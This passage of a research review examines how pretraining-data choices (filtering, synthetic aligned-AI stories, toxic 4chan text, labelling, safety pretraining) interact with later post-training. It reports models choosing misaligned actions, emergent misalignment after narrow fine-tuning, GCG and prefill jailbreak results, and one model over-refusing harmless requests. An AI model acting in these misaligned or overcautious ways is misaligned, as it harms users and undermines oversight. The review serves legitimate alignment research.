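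After post-training, it is no longer clear whether the filter helps or hurts. With the instructions-only prompt, the two methods conflict, since the rate is 13.2% with positive documents alone and 15.6% when the filter is added. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, adding the filter lowers the rate from 9.3% to 7.3%. Multiplying the separate ratios would predict 7.7%, so the two effects are close to independent on the ratio scale.

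Tice and colleagues also added the positive documents later in training, on both corpora. In one version the documents appear only in midtraining. In another, the model finishes midtraining and then trains on one billion extra tokens, half of them synthetic. This table gives the rates on the article questions for each corpus as unfiltered / filtered:

| Positive documents | Before post-training | After, instructions only | After, helpful, honest, and harmless |
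|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% / 30.9% | 34.9% / 30.8% | 33.5% / 27.7% |
| Throughout training | 9.2% / 4.2% | 13.2% / 15.6% | 9.3% / 7.3% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% / 2.3% | 24.2% / 20.4% | 13.8% / 12.6% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.9% / 2.8% | 15.2% / 11.9% | 9.4% / 12.4% |

Without positive documents, the filter still gains 6.8 points after post-training, averaged over all four system prompts. With positive documents, it gains 1.3 points, averaged over the prompts and the three ways of adding the documents, and it makes things worse in four of the twelve comparisons. Tice and colleagues conclude that the filter isn't worth its complexity or the risk of losing useful data. That seems right for this blocklist, but a drop from 9.3% to 7.3% removes about a fifth of the remaining misaligned choices, so a simpler and more precise filter could still be worth having.

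The table also shows that base-model results can be misleading. The model with the extra stage at the end had the lowest rate before post-training, 0.9%, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model trained on positive documents throughout. After post-training, its rate under the instructions-only prompt was 15.2%, slightly worse than the 13.2% of the model with documents throughout. Post-training raised the rate of every model with positive documents under that prompt. Under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the rate of the model with documents throughout stayed almost the same. So post-training gave no measurable improvement beyond the effect of the documents, although the final model was still far better than one with post-training alone.

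### The effect of negative documents

On the article questions, a model trained with extra text about misbehaving AI was more misaligned than the unfiltered model before post-training, but less misaligned afterwards. Adding these negative documents throughout training raised the misalignment rate before post-training from 44.7% to 50.8%, although it had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, the same model's misalignment rate with the instructions-only prompt was 26.9%, compared with 34.9% for the unfiltered model and 30.8% for the filtered one. Post-training lowered its rate by 23.9 points, compared with 9.8 for the unfiltered model.

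Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have argued about toxic text. If so, filtering could weaken post-training by removing that exposure. But the timing of the exposure matters, since models that saw the negative documents only in midtraining or only in the extra final stage ended up at 44.6% and 45.7%, worse than the unfiltered model.

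The good result may also be unreliable, because the model whose training data included negative documents throughout became much more aligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the proportion of negative documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their setup and have no clear explanation for the change. A second run would show whether it happens reliably.

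### Why positive documents might do more than a filter

Tice and colleagues think the difference comes from what each model could learn in training. Their positive documents often show an AI considering a misaligned action and then choosing the aligned one. A filtered model has had almost no training on AI behaviour in high-stakes situations, so it has little to draw on when tested on that kind of choice.

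A personality test offers some support. Before post-training, the filtered model's scores on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy were worse than the unfiltered model's and closer to chance. Tice and colleagues take this as a sign that the filtered model had a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave. But it must have had some grasp, because on the main test it picked the aligned option 69% of the time on the article questions and 78% on the textbook ones. It could have learned about honesty and obedience from text about people.

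Another possible explanation is that the documents work because they come before post-training and shape what the model learns from it, and that their exact content matters less. The late-insertion results don't fit this well. Adding documents at the end of base training gave nearly the same final rate as adding them throughout, while adding them in midtraining gave a worse one, so starting earlier didn't steadily help. A cleaner test would give the ordinary unfiltered model the same set of documents at different points, including after post-training, because the existing comparison changes both timing and quantity.

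The documents' content clearly matters. The researchers also tried two collections of stories, one of them nearly 900 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, but both did much worse than the documents based on test scenarios. Positive documents also cut misalignment on the textbook questions from 39.6% to 5.9%, so the model can't have been relying only on memorised answers. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dangers, so the documents' advantage over the filter may be smaller in situations that look less like the test.

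Filtering could also do harm that the test can't detect. A model trained without text about reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way its designers didn't intend, may be less likely to try it during reinforcement learning. But if it stumbles on a hack that training then rewards, it has less context for treating the hack as a narrow exception, and might generalise to worse behaviour elsewhere. Filtering out AI safety research would also make a model less useful for work on AI safety. Positive documents are limited too, because an AI that behaves well in a story could be sincere or waiting for a better opportunity. Stories in which the AI has many chances to turn on people and never does might help, but a two-option test can't measure whether a model has learned the difference.

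### What further training did

If post-training had only hidden the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models, more training might bring it back. To test this, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of benign multiple-choice questions and Python problems. The models generally kept their post-training misalignment rates and showed no return to the base models' rates. This suggests that the overlap is more than a temporary effect of SFT and DPO, at least when the further training uses this kind of harmless data.

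They also tested emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored the models' answers to open questions for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

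All four models became misaligned after training on each of the three datasets, and neither the filter nor the positive documents consistently protected them. After training on risky financial advice, the model with positive documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Misalignment rates on the two-option scenarios also rose substantially. O'Brien, a co-author of the study, has since restated this negative result and says the team is looking for ways to make a model's aligned persona robust when post-training accidentally favours a misaligned one.

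### How much a two-option test can tell

The scenarios seem to measure something about alignment. GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under a "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, and 99% of the time when prompted to answer as a misaligned AI would. But this also means the right answers are obvious to a strong model. Picking the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task without listed options. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their models were too weak for tests with tools or long contexts.

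The study also tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its misalignment rate with the instructions-only prompt is 15.2%, close to the 13.2% of the model with positive documents and less than half the 34.9% of the unfiltered model. The study borrowed its SFT and DPO recipe from OLMo 3 but left out the reinforcement learning stage. OLMo 3 differs in many other ways too, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of that stage, but it shows that a model of similar size can reach a low rate without this filter or these documents. The room for improvement, and perhaps the overlap, could be quite different with a stronger pipeline.

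### Follow-up studies in 2026

Follow-up work has mostly added documents, so it provides more evidence on whether an alignment prior survives later training than on the filter. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary experiments in which OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini reasoning model on fictional scenarios about aligned AIs, between pretraining and reinforcement learning for capabilities. In its review of earlier work, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects tended to disappear during reasoning post-training and brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests. It also describes a more encouraging result from Anthropic, where training on documents about a constitution (a written set of principles for the model) improved behaviour in agent tests, and the effect could persist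 through reinforcement learning.

Baines and colleagues ran their own experiments in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading ships. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules. They then gave it 8,192 SFT examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice was no longer the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the SFT examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%, although in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

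In another of their experiments, the SFT examples clearly demonstrated five of the charter's rules, and models followed those five almost perfectly with or without the midtraining. For two rules that the SFT examples left out, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53%. This fits the idea that gains overlap where later training already covers a behaviour and add more where it doesn't. When the researchers replaced demonstrations of those two rules in the midtraining documents with plain descriptions, the benefit shrank. In a separate test on a smaller model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% after SFT but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run, and none of the experiments used preference pairs.

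Geodesic Research, the lab behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now argues that long reinforcement learning for capabilities may be the most critical source of misalignment, and wants to find starting points whose alignment persists through it. Young describes one attempt, which is closer to labelling than to filtering. It midtrains Nemotron 120B, a much larger model, on documents in which AIs can be misaligned only in a special mode that begins with a new token. The aim is to keep any misalignment the model later learns within that mode.

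## When removing toxic text weakens later detoxification

In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI ended up better aligned than the unfiltered model, but this result came from a single run and remains unexplained. Research on toxic text (insults, slurs and threats) has shown the same pattern more systematically. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adding toxic text to a small model's pretraining data made the model more abusive before post-training but less abusive afterwards. If this holds generally, filtering out toxic text can improve the base model and still make the finished model worse.

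### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues pretrained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on text from C4 and 4chan. C4 is a web corpus already filtered for toxic and low-quality text, and 4chan is an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, using different seeds. The models trained without 4chan text represent a developer who filters, and the others represent developers who don't.

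The researchers measured toxicity using 3,000 prompts sampled from each of two collections. Toxigen contains benign statements and toxic ones aimed at 13 demographic groups. Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw out abuse. The Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100.

They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful output. They also used SFT on general instruction data, and DPO on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set of preference pairs. Finally, they tried activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes. These are the scores for the clean model and the model with 10% 4chan text:

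| Later treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |

Filtering out 4chan lowers the Toxigen score by 8.1 points without later treatment but raises it by 11.4 points with DPO. The interaction is 38.86 − 41.40 − 27.45 + 49.50, or 19.5 points. The two methods conflict, because the model with both is more toxic than the model with DPO alone. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the filter reduces toxicity by 14.9 points without DPO and increases it by 16.7 points with DPO.

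The 4chan text must have changed how the model responded to DPO, because overlap between filtering and DPO can't explain this result. If DPO merely removed abuse that the filter would have prevented anyway, the filter's advantage could shrink to nothing but wouldn't become a disadvantage.

SFT had a much milder effect. It lowered the 4chan model's Toxigen score by 11.9 points and the clean model's by 2.1, leaving them 1.7 points apart. A gap that small could easily be noise, so SFT seems to have erased the filter's benefit without clearly reversing it.

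It is unclear from the paper whether DPO started from the base models or the SFT models. If it started from the SFT models, they are the right baseline for measuring what DPO adds, and the interaction is 9.8 points instead of 19.5. DPO would then have lowered the 4chan model's score by 10.2 points and the clean model's by 0.4. Either way, a developer who uses DPO gets a score 11.4 points worse with the filter than without it.

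Adding more toxic text reduced toxicity after DPO only up to a point. The Toxigen score was 38.86 with no 4chan text, 33.91 at 5%, 27.45 at 10%, 26.88 at 15% and 29.34 at 20%. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the lowest score was 13.02, at 10%. The SFT scores also fell and then rose, but stayed within two points of each other on Toxigen. Li and colleagues call 10% the sweet spot for their setup and say developers would have to find their own figure by experiment.

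The DPO scores don't include a measure of variation between seeds. But each share of 4chan data had its own pretraining run, so random variation is unlikely to have produced such a smooth curve.

### Why more toxic text might help

Li and colleagues' explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. As a model reads or writes, its internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Earlier research suggests that the model often represents a feature, such as whether a text is toxic, by moving this point in a particular direction. There are usually more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some must partly overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

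Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means another feature lies along the same line. If toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from informal speech. Detoxification strong enough to remove most of the toxicity would therefore damage the model's other abilities.

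The hypothesis is that rare features end up more entangled, because training has little reason to give them a direction of their own. Li and colleagues tested this on a toy transformer with a four-dimensional internal state. The training data came from three Markov chains, which are simple processes that generate each symbol from the one before it. Each chain contributed four distinct sequences, making twelve features in all. Geometry requires at least one pair of twelve directions in four dimensions to overlap by

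$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

or more. The researchers made one chain rarer than the others and trained ten models on each mixture. As the rare chain's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell towards the average for the other features, which was around 0.8. Even common features were therefore heavily entangled in this tiny model.

The researchers looked for the same effect in OLMo-1B using probes, which are simple linear classifiers. Each probe had to tell toxic text from harmless text using the activations of a single attention head, one of the model's many small components. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The 4chan model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters for steering because the method acts on only 30 heads.

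The steering results fit the explanation well. Weak steering cut the 4chan model's Toxigen score by 33 points and the clean model's by 5, while raising each model's prediction loss on ordinary web text by only 0.03. The 4chan model's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the clean model scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88 with strong steering, and the 4chan model scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, which is about even.

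The evidence for the mechanism is incomplete because Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. Probe accuracy measures how easily toxicity can be detected, not how much its direction overlaps with others. Entanglement also doesn't explain the upturn above 10% to 15% 4chan text. Presumably the extra text also makes the model more likely to write abuse, and this eventually outweighs the benefit of a clearer representation.

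### What DPO does to toxic features

Steering pushes a model's activations along a direction identified in advance, so a cleaner direction should obviously help. It's less obvious why DPO should benefit, since it only adjusts weights to fit preference pairs.

Li and colleagues drew on a finding from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, in which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million parameters. Lee and colleagues found vectors in the model's weights that make abusive words more likely when the text activates them. They then applied DPO to pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. The toxic vectors hardly changed, but many tiny changes across the layers added up to an offset that kept the model's internal state away from the regions that activate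 them. When the researchers multiplied the weights that trigger seven of these vectors by ten, making them easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458.

Li and colleagues reasoned that if post-training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, pretraining might as well make that knowledge clear enough for the model to recognise what it should avoid.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later corrected part of this account by repeating the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. Copying the post-DPO activations of the 256 most toxic neurons into each original model reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it closer, but the net effect was less toxicity.

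This correction is compatible with Li and colleagues' explanation and may support it. If DPO works through a net shift along a toxicity direction, the shift should do less damage when that direction overlaps less with other directions. But this is an inference, since neither study of DPO's internals compared models with different amounts of toxic pretraining text.

### A theory about reasoning

In the ICML paper *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) offer a theory that sounds relevant. They argue that balanced pretraining data can create latent abilities that appear only after post-training, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks the model has already partly learned.

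The mathematical analysis covers a much simpler problem, in which a transformer infers the hidden weights of a linear equation from examples in its prompt. After pretraining, the transformer refines its guess over several steps. In a one-dimensional version with long prompts, each step multiplies the size of the error by about $\delta/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the pretraining inputs and $\delta$ is the extra variance in the new task. If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, three steps reduce the error to about an eighth. If $\sigma^2$ is only 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1, three steps multiply the error by about 1,000, and training based only on the final answer becomes unstable.

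The theory from Javanmard and colleagues makes it more plausible that pretraining data can have a hidden benefit, as Akter and colleagues reported for reasoning data, but it isn't evidence about toxic text. By analogy, a filtered corpus might give later training a poor starting point because it contains little variation in toxicity. However, the theory is about learning to solve a task, whereas detoxification teaches a model not to do something. Javanmard and colleagues also model reinforcement learning as regression on the final answer, with no preference pairs, and their analysis doesn't involve entangled features. Their largest experiment used a transformer with 9.5 million parameters.

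### Reasons to doubt the size of the conflict

The preference data may be the biggest problem. UltraFeedback is designed for general helpfulness, and training the clean model on it reduced the Toxigen score by only 6%. Lee and colleagues' pairs, which contrast toxic and harmless text, cut toxicity by about half or more in all four models that Yang and colleagues tested. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different prompts and classifiers and those four models had probably seen toxic text in pretraining. But if targeted pairs also worked well on a clean model, much of the conflict could disappear. Training Li and colleagues' models on Lee and colleagues' pairs would be an easy way to test this.

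4chan posts also have a recognisable style, so a model can learn to treat them as a separate kind of text and avoid that style when DPO rewards polite, helpful answers. In an ordinary web crawl, abuse is scattered among comments, news reports and fiction. A filter that removes it also removes some of the surrounding material, and the remaining abuse may be harder for the model to separate from other text. The experiment tested adding 4chan to a clean corpus, and filtering a dirty one may have different effects.

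A smaller concern is that the 10% model trained on roughly a tenth more text than the clean model. Li and colleagues also compared checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens, but only on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The scores were 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.1% at 10%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The clean model and the 10% model predicted ordinary web text about equally well, so it seems unlikely that the extra training caused an 11-point difference in toxicity.

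All the toxicity scores come from one automatic classifier. Such classifiers can give high scores to text that mentions a minority group, even when it isn't abusive, and Toxigen contains many such mentions. DPO might have led the 4chan model to change the subject more often, which would lower the score whether or not the model had become better at discussing these groups. Human ratings of a sample of outputs would have helped distinguish between these possibilities.

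The jailbreak test is weak evidence that removing toxic text weakens later detoxification. Li and colleagues attacked their models with GCG, which uses access to a model's weights to search for prompts that make it comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. On 200 prompts, that 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 4.9 points if the two samples are independent, so it is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The test didn't include DPO.

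Finally, these models are tiny by current standards, and their training corpora were about a thousandth the size of the one Reflection used for Beam. Even after a filter has removed most of the toxic text, a corpus of trillions of tokens could contain enough for a model to form a clear representation of toxicity, in which case filtering might not weaken later detoxification. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication on a larger model.

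### The nearest follow-up

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested a related idea on OLMo-2-1B. They started from a checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens and trained six copies of it on 500 million more tokens each, using a different source for each copy. They then gave all six the same SFT and the same DPO on UltraFeedback. One source was safety text that combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers with critiques or revisions.

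After SFT, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then made all of them refuse less, since UltraFeedback rewards helpfulness. The refusal rate fell 32.2 points in the copy with ordinary web text and 24.0 points in the copy with safety text. Web text chosen with a different quality filter did not reduce this loss, and general writing about values and AI governance did not reduce it consistently. The safety text also helped when reinforcement learning on arithmetic replaced DPO. Refusal then fell 16.9 points in the copy with ordinary web text and 6.1 points in the copy with safety text.

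Lu and colleagues' results support the broader claim that pretraining on harmful material can change the effect of later preference training, even when tests after SFT show no difference. They don't confirm that raw toxic text helps, because the harmful material came with critiques and made DPO less damaging, whereas the toxic text in Li and colleagues' experiment made DPO more effective. The same preference dataset reduced toxicity in one study and refusals in the other, so a general preference dataset shouldn't be treated as safety training.

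The effect may also matter little at scale. The protection fell from 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint to 3.0 at 504 billion (standard deviation 4.5) and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier measured little difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. Lu and colleagues used three seeds for post-training, but these may not capture variation from the extra pretraining.

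Other work leaves the question open. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on detoxification, uses toxicity filtering and DPO as separate baselines, so it can compare their strength but not show how they combine. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites Maini and colleagues, who also observed that harmful training data could sometimes produce safer models and speculated that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. *Deep Ignorance* contrasts this with dangerous scientific knowledge, where filtering seems to give more lasting protection. This is probably because a model can't reveal a technical fact it never learned, but it can easily learn to be rude without training on 4chan, and the clean OLMo-1B model still scored 41.40 on Toxigen.

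### Keeping toxic text but labelling it

If toxic text teaches a model something useful, a developer could keep it and mark it as toxic. Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared this approach with filtering in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In their version, called conditional training, a classifier scores each sentence and the developer inserts a "good" or "bad" marker before it. When people use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker to encourage that kind of text.

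The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The filtered model's training data excluded the worst-scoring documents and repeated the others to keep the token count equal. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three tasks (avoiding toxicity, avoiding leaks of personal information and following a Python style guide), filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted output. But on the last two tasks it caused the largest loss of general ability of any method, measured by how far the model's predictions diverged from those of a much larger model. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on most ability tests but did worse on code.

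Korbak and colleagues also compared applying preferences throughout pretraining with applying them only in the later part. For the later start, they trained models normally for 50% or 90% of pretraining, then switched to methods such as conditional training. On personal information, the score for unwanted output was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the last half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. They concluded that preventing a model from learning unwanted behavior works better than removing that behavior later.

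That seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that a model could learn toxic habits and end up less toxic after DPO. But the model with markers throughout also saw toxic text, and it had two to ten times as much feedback as the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The feedback came from automatic scores for single passages, not from preference pairs, and Korbak and colleagues left out their reinforcement learning runs because the results weren't competitive. They also didn't give preference training to a model that had already had conditional training, so their experiment can't show whether the gains add together.

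Later evidence on timing is mixed. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models in ordinary use benefit from interventions that begin at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. Lu and colleagues found that their safety text protected refusals when it came last but lost most of its effect when another 500 million tokens of web text followed it. The studies measure different things, so an early start may produce better behaviour overall, while recent exposure may matter more for what the next training stage removes.

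Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its pretraining data. Li and colleagues tested two other labelling schemes, both from Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023). One adds a numerical toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence saying whether the text is toxic. Models trained with these schemes scored 22.02 and 18.99 on Toxigen, better than the 4chan model with DPO, which scored 27.45 (lower is better). On Real Toxicity Prompts they did far worse, scoring 28.32 and 30.09 against 13.02 for the 4chan model with DPO.

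Li and colleagues report results for these labelled models only without DPO, so it isn't known how labelling and DPO would combine. If entanglement is the reason DPO does so little for a clean model, labels ought to help, because they explicitly mark which text is toxic. A labelled model might then respond to DPO as well as the 4chan model did, without needing as much toxic text.

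## Which gains survive further fine-tuning

A gain from pretraining can disappear after safety training and reappear after further fine-tuning. Companies often fine-tune assistants for their own purposes, and even fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can make an assistant more willing to comply with harmful requests. Testing right after post-training and testing after harmless fine-tuning can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a pretraining intervention adds anything.

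### The same models at three points in training

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. The standard model saw the raw text. For the safety-pretrained model, the researchers filtered the web pages, rewrote harmful passages, and added refusals, moral lessons and labels. Each model then had instruction tuning, a form of SFT, on general conversations and safety examples. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. These are the attack success rates at each point:

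| When tested | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 44% | 11% |
| After safety instruction tuning | near zero | near zero |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | about 8% |

Safety pretraining gives a 33-point advantage before instruction tuning and an advantage of about 30 points after the safety-tuned models are fine-tuned further on GSM8K. The advantage almost disappears right after safety tuning, but rates are then so close to zero that there is little room for a difference to show. Testing only the finished assistants would therefore wrongly suggest that safety pretraining is redundant.

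"Near zero" may slightly understate the standard model's starting rate. Maini and colleagues also write that benign fine-tuning nearly quadrupled that rate, so if it ended at 38.8%, it must have started at around 10%.

The results after fine-tuning on GSM8K cover only two of the four models needed to calculate an interaction. The missing two would have had instruction tuning without safety examples. As a rough check, we can substitute the rates from before instruction tuning. Safety tuning alone then gains about 5 points, safety pretraining alone gains 33, and the two together gain about 36. These gains are close to additive mainly because fine-tuning on mathematics problems had removed most of the gain from safety tuning. The substitution is also imperfect because the researchers tested the base models on completing harmful passages instead of answering requests.

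The experiment shows that a pretraining gain can persist through safety SFT. It didn't use preference pairs, so whether the gain would also persist through DPO or RLHF is an open question.

### Removing text and adding text

The safety-pretrained model combines several interventions, and Maini and colleagues added them one at a time. Two classifiers had scored the web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers used whichever score was higher. They measured every step after fine-tuning on GSM8K:

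| Pretraining data | What the step does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Starting point | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | Removes everything scored above 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | Adds safer versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | Adds dialogues based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | Adds articles based on those dialogues | 20.0% |
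| Plus harmfulness tags | Labels unsafe text with a special marker | about 8% |

Only one step is strictly a filter, and it made the model worse, although the 5-point rise could be noise. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the 4chan experiment, where training on a clean corpus left the model harder to detoxify.

The other steps restore material in a different form. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The refusal dialogues turn the most harmful pages into requests that an assistant declines, with reasons. These steps keep some information about harmful subjects and show the model how to handle them.

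The ladder can't show whether the filter was needed, because every addition builds on the filtered corpus. No model was trained on the raw corpus plus the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. If filtering alone does harm, the additions might have worked better without it. They might also have needed it, because otherwise the model would have learned from the harmful original as well as the rewrite.

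The order in which components are added also affects how much of the gain is attributed to each one. Maini and colleagues describe moral education as bringing the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than any other addition. They added it after the refusals, which are built from the same harmful pages, so the refusals may already have provided some of its benefit.

The tags had the largest effect, which is also the hardest to interpret. The researchers inserted a marker at random positions in unsafe passages until markers made up 5% of the text. They designed a decoding method called SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes and, at each step, discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the marker. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate was about 30% when the tags were used only in instruction tuning,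 compared with about 8% when they were already in the pretraining data.

That comparison favours early labelling, but the models with tags in pretraining also got some tagged examples during instruction tuning, which the untagged models didn't. Decoding may also matter, since *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tags as substantially less effective without SafeBeam.

They also tested SafeLM, the model that the *Safety Pretraining* team released, on ordinary requests. It complied with 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for their own standard model, and refused to write an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare. *Safety Pretraining* had reported no extra refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the two studies compared SafeLM with standard models that were trained differently, but some of SafeLM's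 low attack success rate may come from refusing too much.

### Starting the interventions later

In these experiments, the interventions ran from the first token of pretraining. A team with some of the same members varied the starting point in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and switching to the full set of interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model was trained only on safe text, so it represents filtering alone.

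With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before instruction tuning, and the one with safe text alone was the least safe. Later starts also did best right after instruction tuning, but after fine-tuning on GSM8K, only the 20% start still led. A developer who stopped testing after instruction tuning could therefore have chosen a starting point that holds up less well under further fine-tuning.

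SafeBeam worked best with the earliest start at all three points, which makes sense because it relies on the model having learned what the marker means. Results from simple classifiers support this: they separated safe from harmful text more easily when using internal activations from models that had started earlier, especially with tags. But under GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights to search for harmful prompts, SafeBeam worked best with a start at 20% or 60%. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to results under GCG.

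The researchers suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language. However, a later start also means less safety material. The altered corpus covered all 600 billion tokens for the earliest start, 480 billion for the 20% start and 240 billion for the 60% start. They point out that more safety material didn't consistently produce a safer model. This rules out more always being better, but an intermediate amount could still be best regardless of when it is introduced. Keeping the number of altered documents fixed, by packing them more densely into the runs that start later, would separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

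The error ranges for attack success account for repeated sampling of answers but not for variation between pretraining runs. Preserving general ability is little reason to delay the start, since average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% for the earliest start, 36.7% for the 20% start and 35.6% for the 60% start.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues argue that a model trained on a corpus with no harmful text can still work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They tested this in MedSafetyWorld, an invented world of drugs and their effects. The statement that drug B leads to heart failure is useful information about a side effect, but the reverse statement, that heart failure can be caused by drug B, would help someone who wants to harm a patient. They trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on different versions of this world and then taught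 them to refuse harmful requests.

All the models refused direct requests. But when an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, a model whose corpus had no reverse statements about harmful effects gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time before benign fine-tuning and 43.2% after. A model whose corpus had the dangerous statements rewritten as warnings gave it more often, 43.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 62.0% after.

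This benign fine-tuning was an unusually demanding test because naming drugs that produce safe effects is almost the same skill as naming drugs that produce harmful ones. The rates therefore aren't directly comparable with results after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The filter had also left in side effects that the model could use to infer the answer.

Removing all mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of that fall was inevitable because the permitted questions included some about side effects.

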